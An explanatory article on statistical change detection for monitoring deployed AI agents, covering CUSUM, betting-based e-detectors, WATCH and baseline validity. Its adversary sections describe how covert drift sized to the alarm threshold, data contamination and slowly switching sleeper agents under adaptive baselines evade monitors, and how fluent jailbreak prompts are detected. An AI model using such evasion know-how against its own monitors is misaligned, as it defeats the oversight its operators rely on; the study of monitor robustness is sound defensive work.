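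The guarantee holds as long as the chance that the next ticket is unsolved is at most 5 per cent, whatever has happened so far, so the audits needn't be independent. An auditor could grade tickets anywhere from 0 to 1, and the same bets would work without any model of how the grades are distributed. Shin and colleagues demonstrated this with the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that no difference exceeded 80 points and that the average before the change was at most −1. With a guaranteed mean time to false alarm of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

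Weaker assumptions can delay detection. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) studies normally distributed data where the usual mean is known but the variance is not. For a shift of δ standard deviations, the evidence per observation is ½ ln(1 + δ²), compared with ½δ² when the variance is known. A shift of one standard deviation therefore takes 44 per cent longer to detect, and a shift of 0.4 takes 8 per cent longer.

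E-detectors also limit the chance of early false alarms, which a long mean time to false alarm does not. A rule that raises an alarm at the first audit half the time, and otherwise waits for 20,000 audits, has a mean time of about 10,000 but would be useless. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an e-detector with threshold b has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm within the first t observations. With a threshold of 10,000, the chance in the first 100 audits is at most 1 per cent.

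### A bettor that learns what to look for

The bets on audits concern a single number, but transcripts could change in many ways, and a monitor that looks for one of them may miss the others. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) update the kind of change they bet on as data arrive.

Before each new item, the bettor uses the earlier items to estimate when a change may have happened. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the items before that point from those after it. The classifier, f, gives a high value to anything that looks like the later items. When the next item arrives, the return on the bet is

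r = f(new item) − average of f over m normal items

and the total money becomes (1 + M)(1 + λr), with λ fixed at 0.5. The m normal items are the *calibration set*. The bettor may not use them when choosing f, because it could then pick a function that happens to be low on those items and win without any change in the stream.

The average over m items only approximates the true normal average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds in the limit as m grows. In simulations with m between 10 and 1,000, the mean time to false alarm exceeded its target in every setting except m = 10 with a target of 10,000. With m = 30 and a target of 300, false alarms were spread over time much as they were for a detector that knew the true average. The experiments on real data all used m = 30.

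Thirty items would be too few for rare failures. If 5 per cent of tickets are normally unsolved, a set of 30 has a 21 per cent chance of containing none. A monitor betting directly on the audit result would then use zero as the normal failure rate. With λ = 0.5, it would typically raise a false alarm after about 250 audits, even with a threshold of 10,000.

Zhou and colleagues compared bettors that used different descriptions of each item. One used embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network produces to represent a text or image, and another used a small set of features extracted from them. A third had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. An ensemble averaged the embedding bettor and the question-based one. The fixed monitors measured either the distance from the average normal item or movement in a direction chosen in advance.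 For one monitor, the researchers set the direction using a description they wrote of the true shift. An "oracle" used the true direction, computed from the post-change data.

They used three datasets:

- In restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambience rose from 52 to 88 per cent. The question-asking bettor was the fastest apart from the oracle, which it nearly matched, and the ensemble came next. The bettor soon arrived at questions such as whether the review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. The fixed monitor with a written description of the shift was slow, which suggests that a correct description in words can still translate into a poor direction among embeddings.
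- In bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17 to 64 per cent, or, in separate streams, the share with white crowns rose from 30 to 95 per cent. The ensemble and the question-asking bettor were fastest in both. For the white crowns, all the learning bettors were about equally fast and clearly beat the fixed monitors.
- The third dataset came from an AI scribe that drafts clinical notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Each item recorded how a rheumatology clinician had edited a draft, and the streams drew on the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe's model. All the learning bettors were substantially faster than the fixed monitors. The ensemble and the embedding bettor did best, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts.

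The scribe results also show that an alarm can reflect an improvement. In one stream, the share of drafts with unnecessary non-clinical material fell from 93 to 60 per cent, and many clinicians said the notes had improved. The questions helped the hospital's AI team interpret the alarm, although Zhou and colleagues warn that a language model may identify something that only accompanies the real cause.

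The evidence on speed is fairly strong, since the learning bettors did well on text, images and real clinical records. The evidence on false alarms is thinner for the bettors that use a language model. Zhou and colleagues tested the other bettors on streams without a change, but for the language-model bettors they relied on the shared code and the theory. They ran only 30 streams per setting because of the cost. For restaurant reviews, the median cost per stream was $2.26 for the question-asking bettor and $13.59 for the scribe. They also kept the bettors from betting on the first 30 items, or 75 for the scribe, so that the bettors could learn from those items first. A change during that period could be mistaken for normal behaviour.

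The company could run such a bettor on every transcript from the support agent, and it might detect that customers had begun to mention a new feature. Even with the longest mean time to false alarm in the simulations, 10,000 items, a company handling 1,000 tickets a day would get a false alarm every ten days on average. Running the bettor on only one ticket in 50 would extend this to 500 days but slow detection.

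### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the company knows about normal behaviour and about the likely break.

| What the company knows | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The normal distribution and roughly the size of the break | CUSUM built for that break | Slow if the break is much smaller |
| The smallest break worth acting on | Robust CUSUM on the least favourable pair | Somewhat slow for large breaks |
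| A short list of possible breaks | Parallel CUSUMs or a mixture | May miss a break unlike any on the list |
| The type of break but not its size | GLR test with a limited window | Misses breaks too small for the window |
| The normal distribution of one or two measurements, but nothing about the break | Binning or density estimation | Blind within bins, or slow while it learns the new shape |
| Models of both distributions, but no usable likelihoods | Robust score-based CUSUM | Needs smooth, continuous data |
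| Only a limit on the normal average | E-detector with several bet sizes | Somewhat slower than a correct likelihood ratio |
| Only a sample of normal transcripts or images | Bettor that learns the direction of change | Also responds to harmless changes |

The support company knows its normal failure rate and can decide how large a rise it would tolerate, so a robust CUSUM built for 10 per cent suits its audits. If the company doubts that its audits are independent, an e-detector that averages over a few bet sizes is safer. It could also run a learning bettor on a sample of transcripts and respond to its alarms by auditing more tickets of the kind that changed. If each monitor averages one false alarm every 500 days, the two together will produce about one every 250 days.

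## Keeping the baseline valid

The robust CUSUM suggested for the support company's audits assumes that 5 per cent of closed tickets normally stay unsolved. That figure comes from the monitor's *baseline*, the reference data that define normal behaviour. If the baseline is wrong, the monitor can raise false alarms or miss real failures.

### Too few reference data

Suppose the company spent 25 days auditing 500 tickets before starting the monitor, and found that 25 of them, or 5 per cent, were unsolved. The true share could easily be 6 per cent, because a sample of 500 would then contain 25 or fewer unsolved tickets about one time in five.

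The CUSUM built for a rise from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.693 for each unsolved ticket and subtracts 0.054 for each solved one. If the true share is p, the average score is

0.693p − 0.054(1 − p)

The table shows what happens when the company believes the share is 5 per cent and sets the threshold so that false alarms should be 200,000 audits apart. The times are approximate.

| True normal share unsolved | Average score per audit | Mean time to false alarm (audits) |
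|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | −0.017 | 200,000 |
| 6 per cent | −0.009 | 13,000 |
| 7 per cent | −0.002 | 2,300 |
| 8 per cent | +0.006 | 900 |

An error of one percentage point makes false alarms about 15 times as frequent. At 8 per cent, the sum drifts upwards even though nothing has changed, and the alarm goes off after about six weeks.

The same thing happens with continuous measurements. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) considers a CUSUM that looks for a rise of one standard deviation and has a mean time to false alarm of 100 observations when the normal mean is known. If the mean is estimated too low, every observation adds the size of that error to the sum. With 25 reference observations, a standard approximation gives a mean time to false alarm of about 43 observations if the estimate is one standard error too low,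 and about 272 if it is one standard error too high. With 1,000 reference observations, the figures are 86 and 116. Stricter thresholds magnify the effect. If the threshold is set for a mean time of 10,000 observations, an estimate 0.1 standard deviations too low reduces that to about 2,800.

The average of 43 and 272 is 157, which is better than the intended 100, but a company with the low estimate gets false alarms more than twice as often as it planned. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) warns that early false alarms can become more likely even while the average time to a false alarm increases. Lowering the threshold to bring the average back to 100 would give that company even more false alarms.

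Gandy and Kvaløy instead raise the threshold to allow for an unlucky reference sample. They draw many artificial reference sets from the estimated distribution, re-estimate the baseline from each one, and calculate how far the threshold would have to move to keep the intended time to false alarm. They then raise the threshold enough to cover 90 per cent of the cases. (Greenberg and Mannor bootstrap whole episodes for a different purpose, to allow for repeated testing.) With 100 reference observations, the threshold in the example rises from 2.84 to about 3.5, and the average delay rises from about six observations to seven, which seems a small increase for this protection.

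### Observations that depend on one another

More reference data do not help if the observations are not independent. Suppose audited tickets came in pairs with identical results because each fault affected two customers. A CUSUM that treated them as independent would count the evidence twice, so it would reach a threshold of 9.21 when the real evidence was only 4.6. The guaranteed time to a false alarm would then fall from 10,000 audits to 200 audits (100 pairs).

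Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured this kind of damage in models that forecast the next 96 values of a series. Each forecast gets an error score once the values are known, and consecutive scores share 95 of their 96 values. The monitor was a betting process with at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, provided the order of the scores carries no information. In simulations where nothing changed, it raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every score used fresh data, and in 58 or 59 when the scores overlapped. The support company would make the same mistake if each day it recorded the share of customers who had returned in the past week, because consecutive figures would have six of their seven days in common.

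Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in the simulations. On five public data streams, it reduced the share of runs with an alarm from about 65 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent, although part of that fall may have come from having far fewer scores.

Another remedy is to predict each observation from the previous one and monitor the prediction errors. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes a weakness of this method, which is that the errors reveal a shift at first but shrink once the predictions adjust to it. If each prediction keeps 90 per cent of the previous observation's deviation from normal, a lasting rise of 1 produces an error of 1 on the first observation and 0.1 on every later one.

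For language models, the dependence has several sources. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, represents each interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback that follows, all of which may depend on the interactions before. The change to detect is then a change in the distribution of a score *given the past*. A CUSUM for this problem adds

ln [f₁(Zₜ | past) / f₀(Zₜ | past)]

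where Zₜ is the monitored score at interaction t.

Suppose faults come in clusters, so that 4 per cent of tickets are unsolved when the previous audit found a solved ticket and 24 per cent when it found an unsolved one. The overall share is still 5 per cent. But in the betting game with λ = 2, the average multiplier after an unsolved ticket is 0.24 × 2.9 + 0.76 × 0.9 = 1.38, so the bettors profit even when nothing has changed, and the e-detector's guarantee no longer holds. The company can repair the game by replacing 0.05 in the bets with 0.04 after a solved ticket and 0.24 after an unsolved one. However, only about 25 of its 500 reference audits followed an unsolved ticket, so its estimate of the 24 per cent would have a standard error of more than eight percentage points.

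### A decline that starts inside the reference period

A monitor can also learn its baseline from data that already contain the failure. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found this in 100-turn conversations where a model tracked a budget, warehouse stock, a laboratory protocol or a project schedule. Each turn reported events and asked a question with an exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B answered with the full conversation in view.

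The models' accuracy fell from about 60 per cent in the first five turns to about 10 per cent after turn 20. It fell even in conversations whose questions never became harder. When they instead received a correct summary of the current state and only the latest message, accuracy over the whole conversation was 52 to 59 points higher.

Accuracy declined from the first turn, so there was no normal period from which to learn a baseline. A detector calibrated on turns 21 to 40 would set its baseline at 10 per cent accuracy. Other signals did not reveal the decline either. For GPT-4o-mini, the similarity between repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy collapsed, because the model kept reasoning from the same wrong state.

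Şenol tested several standard detectors, including the CUSUM, in two further settings. The first replayed short mathematical tasks, switching partway from prompts without the model's earlier replies to prompts that included them. The best single-stream configuration detected 6.7 per cent of the changes. The second used the conversations with correct summaries, which removed the early collapse and left only scheduled increases in difficulty. Şenol developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to the other two models. Within 33 turns of the change, it detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma.

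Those last figures partly reflect the rule's design. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, even though some changes came at turn 34. A later version with a baseline from turns 1 to 30 detected 14 of 18 drifting conversations on Llama, but raised false alarms in 3 of 12 conversations where difficulty stayed constant.

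A single conversation also contains little evidence. In Şenol's simulations, where normal accuracy was 80 per cent, accuracy had to fall by about 50 points before a detector watching one conversation caught the drop 80 per cent of the time. Pooling the same turn across six conversations reduced the required drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. The support company should therefore compare turn 15 of today's conversations with turn 15 of earlier ones known to have gone well, rather than compare each conversation with its own beginning.

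### Outcomes that depend on the agent's choices

An agent can change the data its monitor receives. Suppose half of all tickets are easy and half are hard, and the agent closes them all, leaving 1 per cent of the easy ones and 9 per cent of the hard ones unsolved, or 5 per cent overall. Then its advice becomes twice as likely to fail, but it also starts passing nine in ten hard tickets to human staff. The unsolved share of the tickets it closes falls to 3.5 per cent. Customers may be no worse off if the staff solve the rest, but comparing the audits with the old baseline no longer shows whether the advice has got worse.

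*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines the same difficulty in medicine. Its example is an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who see a high predicted risk tend to book an early follow-up appointment. If the appointment prevents a readmission, the algorithm's correct warning looks like an error.

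The proposed remedy is to give more weight to outcomes that the algorithm's influence has made rare. In the support example, each hard ticket the agent closes would count ten times, because the agent closes only one in ten of them. The weighted unsolved share is then 10 per cent, which is the true failure rate of the new advice across all tickets.

With observational data, the weights give the right answer only under two assumptions. *Positivity* requires every kind of case to have some chance of each treatment. If the agent handed off every hard ticket, it would have closed none that could be reweighted. *Conditional exchangeability* requires that, among cases with the same recorded features, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how the case would turn out under each treatment. It fails if the agent keeps the hard tickets that look most promising for reasons nobody records. No one can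 verify the second assumption from the data, and an accurate algorithm puts the first at risk because people follow its advice more closely. Assigning treatments at random with known probabilities satisfies both. Without random assignment, a hospital needs an extra period after deployment to learn how clinicians respond to the algorithm before this kind of monitoring can start.

Feng and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of change, with false alarms limited to 10 per cent over 4,000 patients. A CUSUM that ignored the algorithm's influence was the fastest to detect a rise in risk for everyone, because the algorithm's apparent accuracy had already dropped at deployment, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients with follow-up appointments, who were otherwise uncommon, and slowed it when the change affected patients without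 them. The fastest corrected method did not use these weights and instead checked whether the predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients. This test is stricter and harder to interpret, and it may flag a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

### Following harmless change

Even a correct baseline can become outdated when agents' behavior changes in harmless ways. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked one another questions, some with answers that changed over time. A chart with limits fixed early in the run repeatedly flagged the agents' ordinary learning. A chart that used the latest 200 observations as its baseline avoided most of these alarms, but a moving baseline can also adjust to a slow, deliberate change and fail to flag it.

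A rolling baseline can absorb a sudden change too. If the support company took its last 200 audits as normal and the unsolved share jumped to 10 per cent, the baseline would reach 10 per cent after ten days, but the robust CUSUM needs about 17 days on average to detect that rise. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect in a forecasting model that kept correcting itself. The model absorbed a lasting change within one forecast length, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. A frozen reference is therefore worth keeping even if the deployed system adapts.

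*WATCH* is an attempt to follow harmless changes in the inputs without losing sight of harmful ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, monitor a model that predicts an outcome y from an input x. Each case gets a score v for how strange it is, such as the size of the prediction error. The monitor then ranks the new case against the reference cases:

p = sum of the weights of all cases with a higher score + U × (sum of the weights of all cases with the same score, including the new one)

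where U is a random number between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. If nothing has changed and all weights are equal, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bettor multiplies its wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε set to −1, 0 or 1 before each case. As in Li's monitor for judges, large winnings are evidence of a change. Statisticians call a wealth process built on such ranks a *conformal test martingale*.

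WATCH makes the weights unequal after the inputs shift. Suppose billing tickets rise from 20 to 50 per cent of all tickets. Each billing ticket in the reference set gets a weight proportional to 50/20 = 2.5, and every other ticket gets a weight proportional to 50/80 = 0.625, so the weighted set resembles the new mix. In practice, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones estimates these ratios.

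A second betting process looks only at the inputs and decides when the reweighting starts. Together the two processes suggest a cause:

- If only the input process reacts, the inputs have shifted mildly and the weights have compensated.
- If both react, the inputs have shifted too far for the weights to compensate.
- If only the main process raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

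### How well WATCH adapts

Prinster and colleagues tested the first case on American medical expenditure data, with a mild shift after the 500th of 3,000 cases. For each case, the model predicted a range meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The shift did not push the success rate below that target, but the unweighted martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed its ranges and raised no alarm. On images that became brighter, WATCH raised an alarm at the most severe level of corruption but not at the two milder ones.

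WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 observations to detect changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes on three datasets. A method that tracked the error rate directly took 537 to 803, with the same limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. When both kinds of method instead had a mean time to false alarm of 20,000, WATCH's advantage nearly vanished on two of the datasets (102 observations against 111, and 156 against 154), though WATCH was still faster on the third (143 against 193). For a company that can accept occasional false alarms, WATCH's adaptation is therefore a stronger reason to use it than its speed.

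Whether a shift counts as mild depends on the classifier. On one simulated shift, WATCH raised an alarm when it used logistic regression, which could not separate old inputs from new ones, but adapted when it used a small neural network. A moderate shift may also look harmful until the classifier has seen enough new cases.

After the reweighting begins, WATCH compares every new case with the same fixed reference set, so any peculiarity of that set affects all later ranks. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem's guarantee then strictly covers only the first case, unless the monitor draws new reference data each time or has so much that sampling error disappears. Adding new cases to the reference set avoids this problem, but a real change can then contaminate the set.

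Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, keep the reference set fixed, without reweighting, and charge every bet a fee that covers the possible sampling error. In the simplest version the fee is proportional to

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of reference cases and δ the accepted chance that the error is larger. With δ at 5 per cent and 1,000 reference cases, this comes to 0.043, so a bet pays only if the average rank moves by more than that from 0.5. For normally distributed scores, the smallest detectable shift is about 0.15 standard deviations. With 100 reference cases it is about half a standard deviation, and the monitor may never detect anything smaller.

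An earlier version of this method detected changes slowly after long quiet periods. Its median delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal cases. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among bettors that begin at different times, so some of it is left when the change comes. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, their version detected changes two to five times faster than the earlier methods.

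### A proxy break seen through WATCH

WATCH needs the outcome of each case, so the support company could run WATCH's main process only on audited tickets, with a model that predicts whether a ticket was really solved. A hidden change would set off only the main process. An entirely new kind of ticket would probably set off both processes, since no weighting of old tickets can reproduce it.

WATCH is designed not to raise an alarm when a familiar kind of ticket that distinguishes the proxy from the goal becomes more common, even though this is a proxy break. Suppose the agent has always left 17 per cent of billing tickets and 2 per cent of other tickets unsolved. If billing rises from 20 to 50 per cent of tickets, the overall unsolved share rises from 5 to 9.5 per cent. The relation between ticket type and outcome has not changed, so WATCH reweights its reference set, and 9.5 per cent becomes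 the expected share.

Prinster and colleagues call a shift benign if the model's stated uncertainty remains accurate. A shift can therefore count as benign even when the agent fails more customers, as long as the model accurately predicts the higher failure rate. For this reason, a company that uses WATCH to explain alarms should also keep running the ordinary CUSUM on unweighted audits, with a limit on the share of unsolved tickets that stays fixed when the mix of tickets changes.

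## Shifts induced by an adversary

The product changes considered so far had nothing to do with the monitor. An opponent who knows about the monitor can choose a change that it will find hard to detect, and three kinds of opponent could harm the support company:

- An outsider alters the environment. Fraudsters notice that the agent closes billing disputes by granting small refunds, so they send more billing disputes. The agent works as before, but more of its tickets are now distinguishing.
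- Someone contaminates the baseline, for example by filing false complaints while the company is measuring its normal failure rate.
- Someone plants misleading inputs, such as an email with hidden instructions, to change what the agent tries to do.

In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish malicious users from malicious content in an agent's environment. They find that current agents are highly susceptible to long attacks of both kinds.

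### Shifts sized to the alarm

An outsider who controls the environment also controls the size of the shift. In *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025) calculate how much an adversary can gain from this control if they know γ, the monitor's mean time to false alarm. The monitored signal is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows by one per unit of time, and the change adds a steady drift μ. The small-change formulas used earlier for audits are exact for this signal, with both divergences equal to μ²/2. With γ at 10,000 and a drift of 1, the CUSUM's threshold h is 8.5 and the delay is about 15 steps. With a drift of 0.01, h is 0.86 and the delay is about 5,600 steps. The damage in the table is the drift multiplied by the delay.

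| Drift | Threshold h | Average delay | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2.2 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 9,370 | 9 |

Making the drift 100 times smaller, from 1 to 0.01, multiplies the delay by about 375 but the damage by less than four.

Lorden showed that the delay grows with the logarithm of γ when the drift μ is fixed. Ramtin and colleagues prove that this fails when the opponent shrinks the drift as γ grows. If γμ² approaches a constant, the delay becomes a fixed fraction of γ, which is 0.56 when the constant is 1. If γμ² approaches zero, the delay approaches γ itself, so the alarm comes barely sooner than a false alarm would. They call an opponent *covert* when the delay grows in proportion to γ.

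A cleverer statistic would not help, because the CUSUM in these formulas knows the drift exactly and is already optimal.

### Why the damage has a peak

When the drift μ is large, the delay is roughly 2/μ² times a logarithm, so the damage is roughly 2/μ times a logarithm and grows as the drift shrinks. When the drift is very small, the delay can't grow much beyond γ, so the damage is about γμ and shrinks with the drift. The two expressions for the damage are about equal when μ is of the order of 1/√γ. In the Brownian model, the damage equals √γ times a quantity that depends only on μ√γ. The damage peaks at about 0.77√γ, when the drift is about 3.3/√γ.

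A stricter limit on false alarms therefore does much more harm when an adversary chooses the drift than when the drift is accidental. Raising γ from 10,000 to a million increases the detection delay for a drift of 1 from 15 steps to 24, but it increases the worst-case damage tenfold, from 77 to 770. Keeping γ secret offers little protection, because a drift about three times larger or smaller than the most damaging one still does more than 70 per cent of the maximum damage.

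For the support company, a single audit result has a standard deviation of 0.218, so the worst drift is a rise in the unsolved share from 5 per cent to about 5.7 per cent. With γ at 10,000 audits, the alarm would take about 2,330 audits, or nearly four months, to go off, and about 840 more customers would have unsolved problems. At the same false-alarm rate, the large break to 20 per cent would leave about 315 more customers with unsolved problems. The accidental rise to 5.95 per cent considered earlier would leave about 830, which is close to the worst case.

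This changes the best choice of γ. The earlier calculation, with $3,000 per inquiry, $20 per unsolved problem and one break in 10,000 audits, put it at about 28,000 audits. If every break is instead an attack of the most damaging size, the cost per audit is roughly

3,000/γ + 167√γ/10,000

which is smallest when γ is about 5,000. Keeping it at 28,000 would cost about 60 per cent more. Extra audits also buy less than before. If the number of false alarms a year stays the same, the company needs four times as many audits to halve the worst-case damage.

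### Harm out of proportion to the shift

The peak at √γ depends on the assumption that harm per step is proportional to the shift. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, by the same three researchers, relaxes this assumption for separate observations. It measures the shift by the KL divergence D of the pre-change distribution from the post-change one, and assumes that each step does harm equal to D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The worst damage then grows as γ^(1−ρ) and occurs when γD stays near a constant.

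For a small shift in an average, D is proportional to the square of the shift, so if harm is proportional to the shift, ρ = 0.5 and the damage is of order √γ. The smaller ρ is, the less harm depends on how visible the shift is. With γ at 10,000, γ^(1−ρ) is about 4,000 at ρ = 0.1, compared with 100 at ρ = 0.5. If harm grew with the square of the shift, which is just outside the theorem's range, the adversary would gain nothing by making the shift smaller to hide it. In the Brownian example, the damage would fall from 15 at a drift of 1 to 0.56 at a drift of 0.01.

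In customer support, a fraudulent refund of $10,000 counts as one bad ticket, just like an unresolved password request, so a handful of such refunds would cost the company a lot but barely change the share of unsolved tickets. The company can measure the harm more accurately by auditing large refunds more often and by monitoring money lost as well as unsolved tickets. The extreme case is a hidden change, which does harm without causing any divergence in the monitored stream.

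### Contaminated data

An adversary who can falsify some of the data can make a shift impossible to detect. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which each observation has a probability of at most ε of coming from any distribution the adversary chooses. The mean of the remaining, genuine observations changes once.

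Suppose that up to 2 per cent of audit results may be false. A true unsolved share of 5 per cent, with false complaints mixed in, can then produce the same record as a true share of 6.9 per cent with no false results. No rule can distinguish the two cases, for the same reason that no rule can detect a hidden change from the wrong stream.

Tang and colleagues prove the general version. When the shift is smaller than roughly the contamination level, any rule that limits the probability of a false alarm to α has, in the worst case, a probability of at least 1 − α of never raising an alarm. This threshold holds up to a logarithmic factor when extreme values are rare, but larger shifts can go undetected when extreme values are common. If the company knows only that the variance is finite, 1 per cent contamination can hide a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations, twice the most damaging shift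 in the clean Brownian example.

Above this limit, a robust detector that Tang and colleagues propose works almost as well as theory allows. It compares early data with recent data, using medians for short stretches and a robust estimate of the mean for longer ones. For moderate shifts, its delay grows at the same rate as without contamination. But even for very large shifts, the delay can't fall below a minimum that depends on ε, because any single reading might be false. The designers must also supply a value for ε, and the guarantee covers only values below 9 per cent.

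An adversary can also use false data to trigger alarms until staff stop believing them. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) gives a sequential test that keeps its false-alarm guarantee even if the contamination responds to earlier observations. The contaminated fraction, ε, must be less than half the total variation distance between the two distributions being compared. For audit results, that distance is the difference between the two unsolved shares, so a test of 5 against 20 per cent tolerates contamination below 7.5 per cent, and a test of 5 against 10 per cent tolerates contamination below 2.5 per cent. The test assumes that the distribution under normal operation is known, so it doesn't help if the adversary was already corrupting the data when the company measured that distribution.

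### Baselines that learn

A moving baseline treats whatever happened recently as normal, so it can go wrong even when no records are falsified. Helm and colleagues, whose control charts for groups of agents appeared in the last section, examine how an adversary could exploit this. Their results include proofs, simulations and a conjecture.

A chart that compares each observation with the previous w observations provably has only a limited time to detect a lasting shift in the average. Once all w observations come from after the shift, the probability of an alarm returns exactly to the false-alarm rate. The useful period can be much shorter than w, because a large shift also inflates the standard deviation that sets the chart's limits. With limits at three standard deviations, even an enormous shift usually stops causing alarms once post-shift observations make up a tenth of the window, such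 as 20 out of 200. If the alarms stop, that therefore doesn't show that the system has recovered, and the company should freeze the baseline as soon as an alarm sounds.

A CUSUM has the same problem if its reference comes from the same moving window. It keeps the evidence accumulated while the shift was entering the window, but adds none afterwards.

Helm and colleagues also prove that, for any window and threshold, enough compromised agents acting slowly enough can move the system by any amount up to a ceiling while hardly changing the probability of an alarm. The proof assumes that observations are independent, but those in their simulations are not. It also assumes, without deriving them, three conditions that link the agents' misbehaviour to the monitored statistic.

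A second theorem describes a trade-off between learning and security. A fixed baseline raises false alarms when legitimate learning moves the system beyond the baseline's limits, while an adaptive baseline fails to detect misbehaviour that develops slowly enough. The proof establishes both failures, but not the theorem's further claim that a fixed baseline detects adversarial drift. The covert-shift results suggest that such detection could be very slow.

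The simulations used five GPT-4o-mini agents, including a *sleeper agent* that behaved normally at first and later gave false answers. When it switched quickly, the adaptive chart raised several alarms, and the other agents' accuracy fell sharply before partly recovering. When it switched gradually, the chart stayed mostly within its limits, while the other agents' accuracy declined and settled at a lower level.

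Larger simulations replaced the language model with a simple rule for copying answers. In one, 100 sleeper agents among 100,000 planted a false phrase in the memories of 57 per cent of the honest agents. Over 30 runs, the chart raised alarms only 0.65 times as often as in matched runs without an attack. When agents had fewer questions to discuss, a single sleeper agent reached every honest agent, and in networks of 1,000 or more the alarm rate instead rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. An increase that small would be hard to notice in a single deployment.

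Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every adversary. This must be true if legitimate learning and an adversary produce identical data, but it is less convincing for monitors with better evidence, such as whether the agents' answers are correct. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even for monitors that can see agents' internal activations or reasoning, but they leave the question open. The support company can already avoid part of the trade-off by setting a fixed limit on the unsolved share. This limit need not adapt, because the share does not rise when the agent learns something that helps customers. The trade-off applies mainly to monitors of messages, actions and internal signals, which both useful learning and sabotage can change.

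### Detecting a planted input

Sequential detection has a clearer advantage when the manipulation is within a single message. Attackers sometimes run an optimization program to find a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes a language model comply. Early strings looked like gibberish, so a filter could catch them by their *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. Newer programs produce fluent text that gets past such filters.

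Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, monitor the model's uncertainty about the next token instead. If the model gives each possible token v a probability p(v), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

Next-token entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. From each entropy value, the detector subtracts the median over the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), then divides by a robust measure of the spread over that prompt. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) then adds up the results over the user's message.

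The test set for each of six open models contained 1,012 adversarial prompts and 1,012 harmless ones, chosen so that overall perplexity could not separate the two groups. The CUSUM's F1 score ranged from 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best filter that measured perplexity in short windows. The margin was largest on LLaMA-2-7B (0.82 against 0.74) and almost zero on Vicuna-7B. On LLaMA-2-7B the CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.88, and 79.6 per cent of the prompts it flagged were adversarial and set off the alarm inside the added text. For the window filters, that share was 17 to 46 per cent.

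Accumulating evidence across tokens mattered more than the choice of signal. On LLaMA-2-7B, replacing a one-token window with a CUSUM raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy and from 0.73 to 0.87 for the improbability of each token. Although entropy scored lower, Alshaalan and Rodrigues preferred it because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it. The operator writes the system prompt and users can't change it, so the baseline is also hard to contaminate.

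The false-alarm rate is too high for the detector to work alone. The published figures imply that on LLaMA-2-7B it flagged about a fifth of the harmless prompts, although these were deliberately difficult. The CUSUM also subtracts no allowance from each score, so, like DEXTER+C, it tends to climb over a long harmless text. The detector works better as a first filter. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2 per cent of them adversarial, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sent only the prompts with high CUSUM scores to LLaMA Guard, a separate safety model. At the threshold with the best F1 score, this cut calls to LLaMA Guard by 17 to 22 per cent, depending on the LLaMA Guard version, without reducing the quality of detection.

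They don't claim that the entropy detector is optimal, because successive tokens depend on one another and entropy is not a likelihood ratio. They also didn't test it against attackers who optimize to evade it, or against instructions hidden in web pages and other retrieved text, which may be the greater risk for a support agent.

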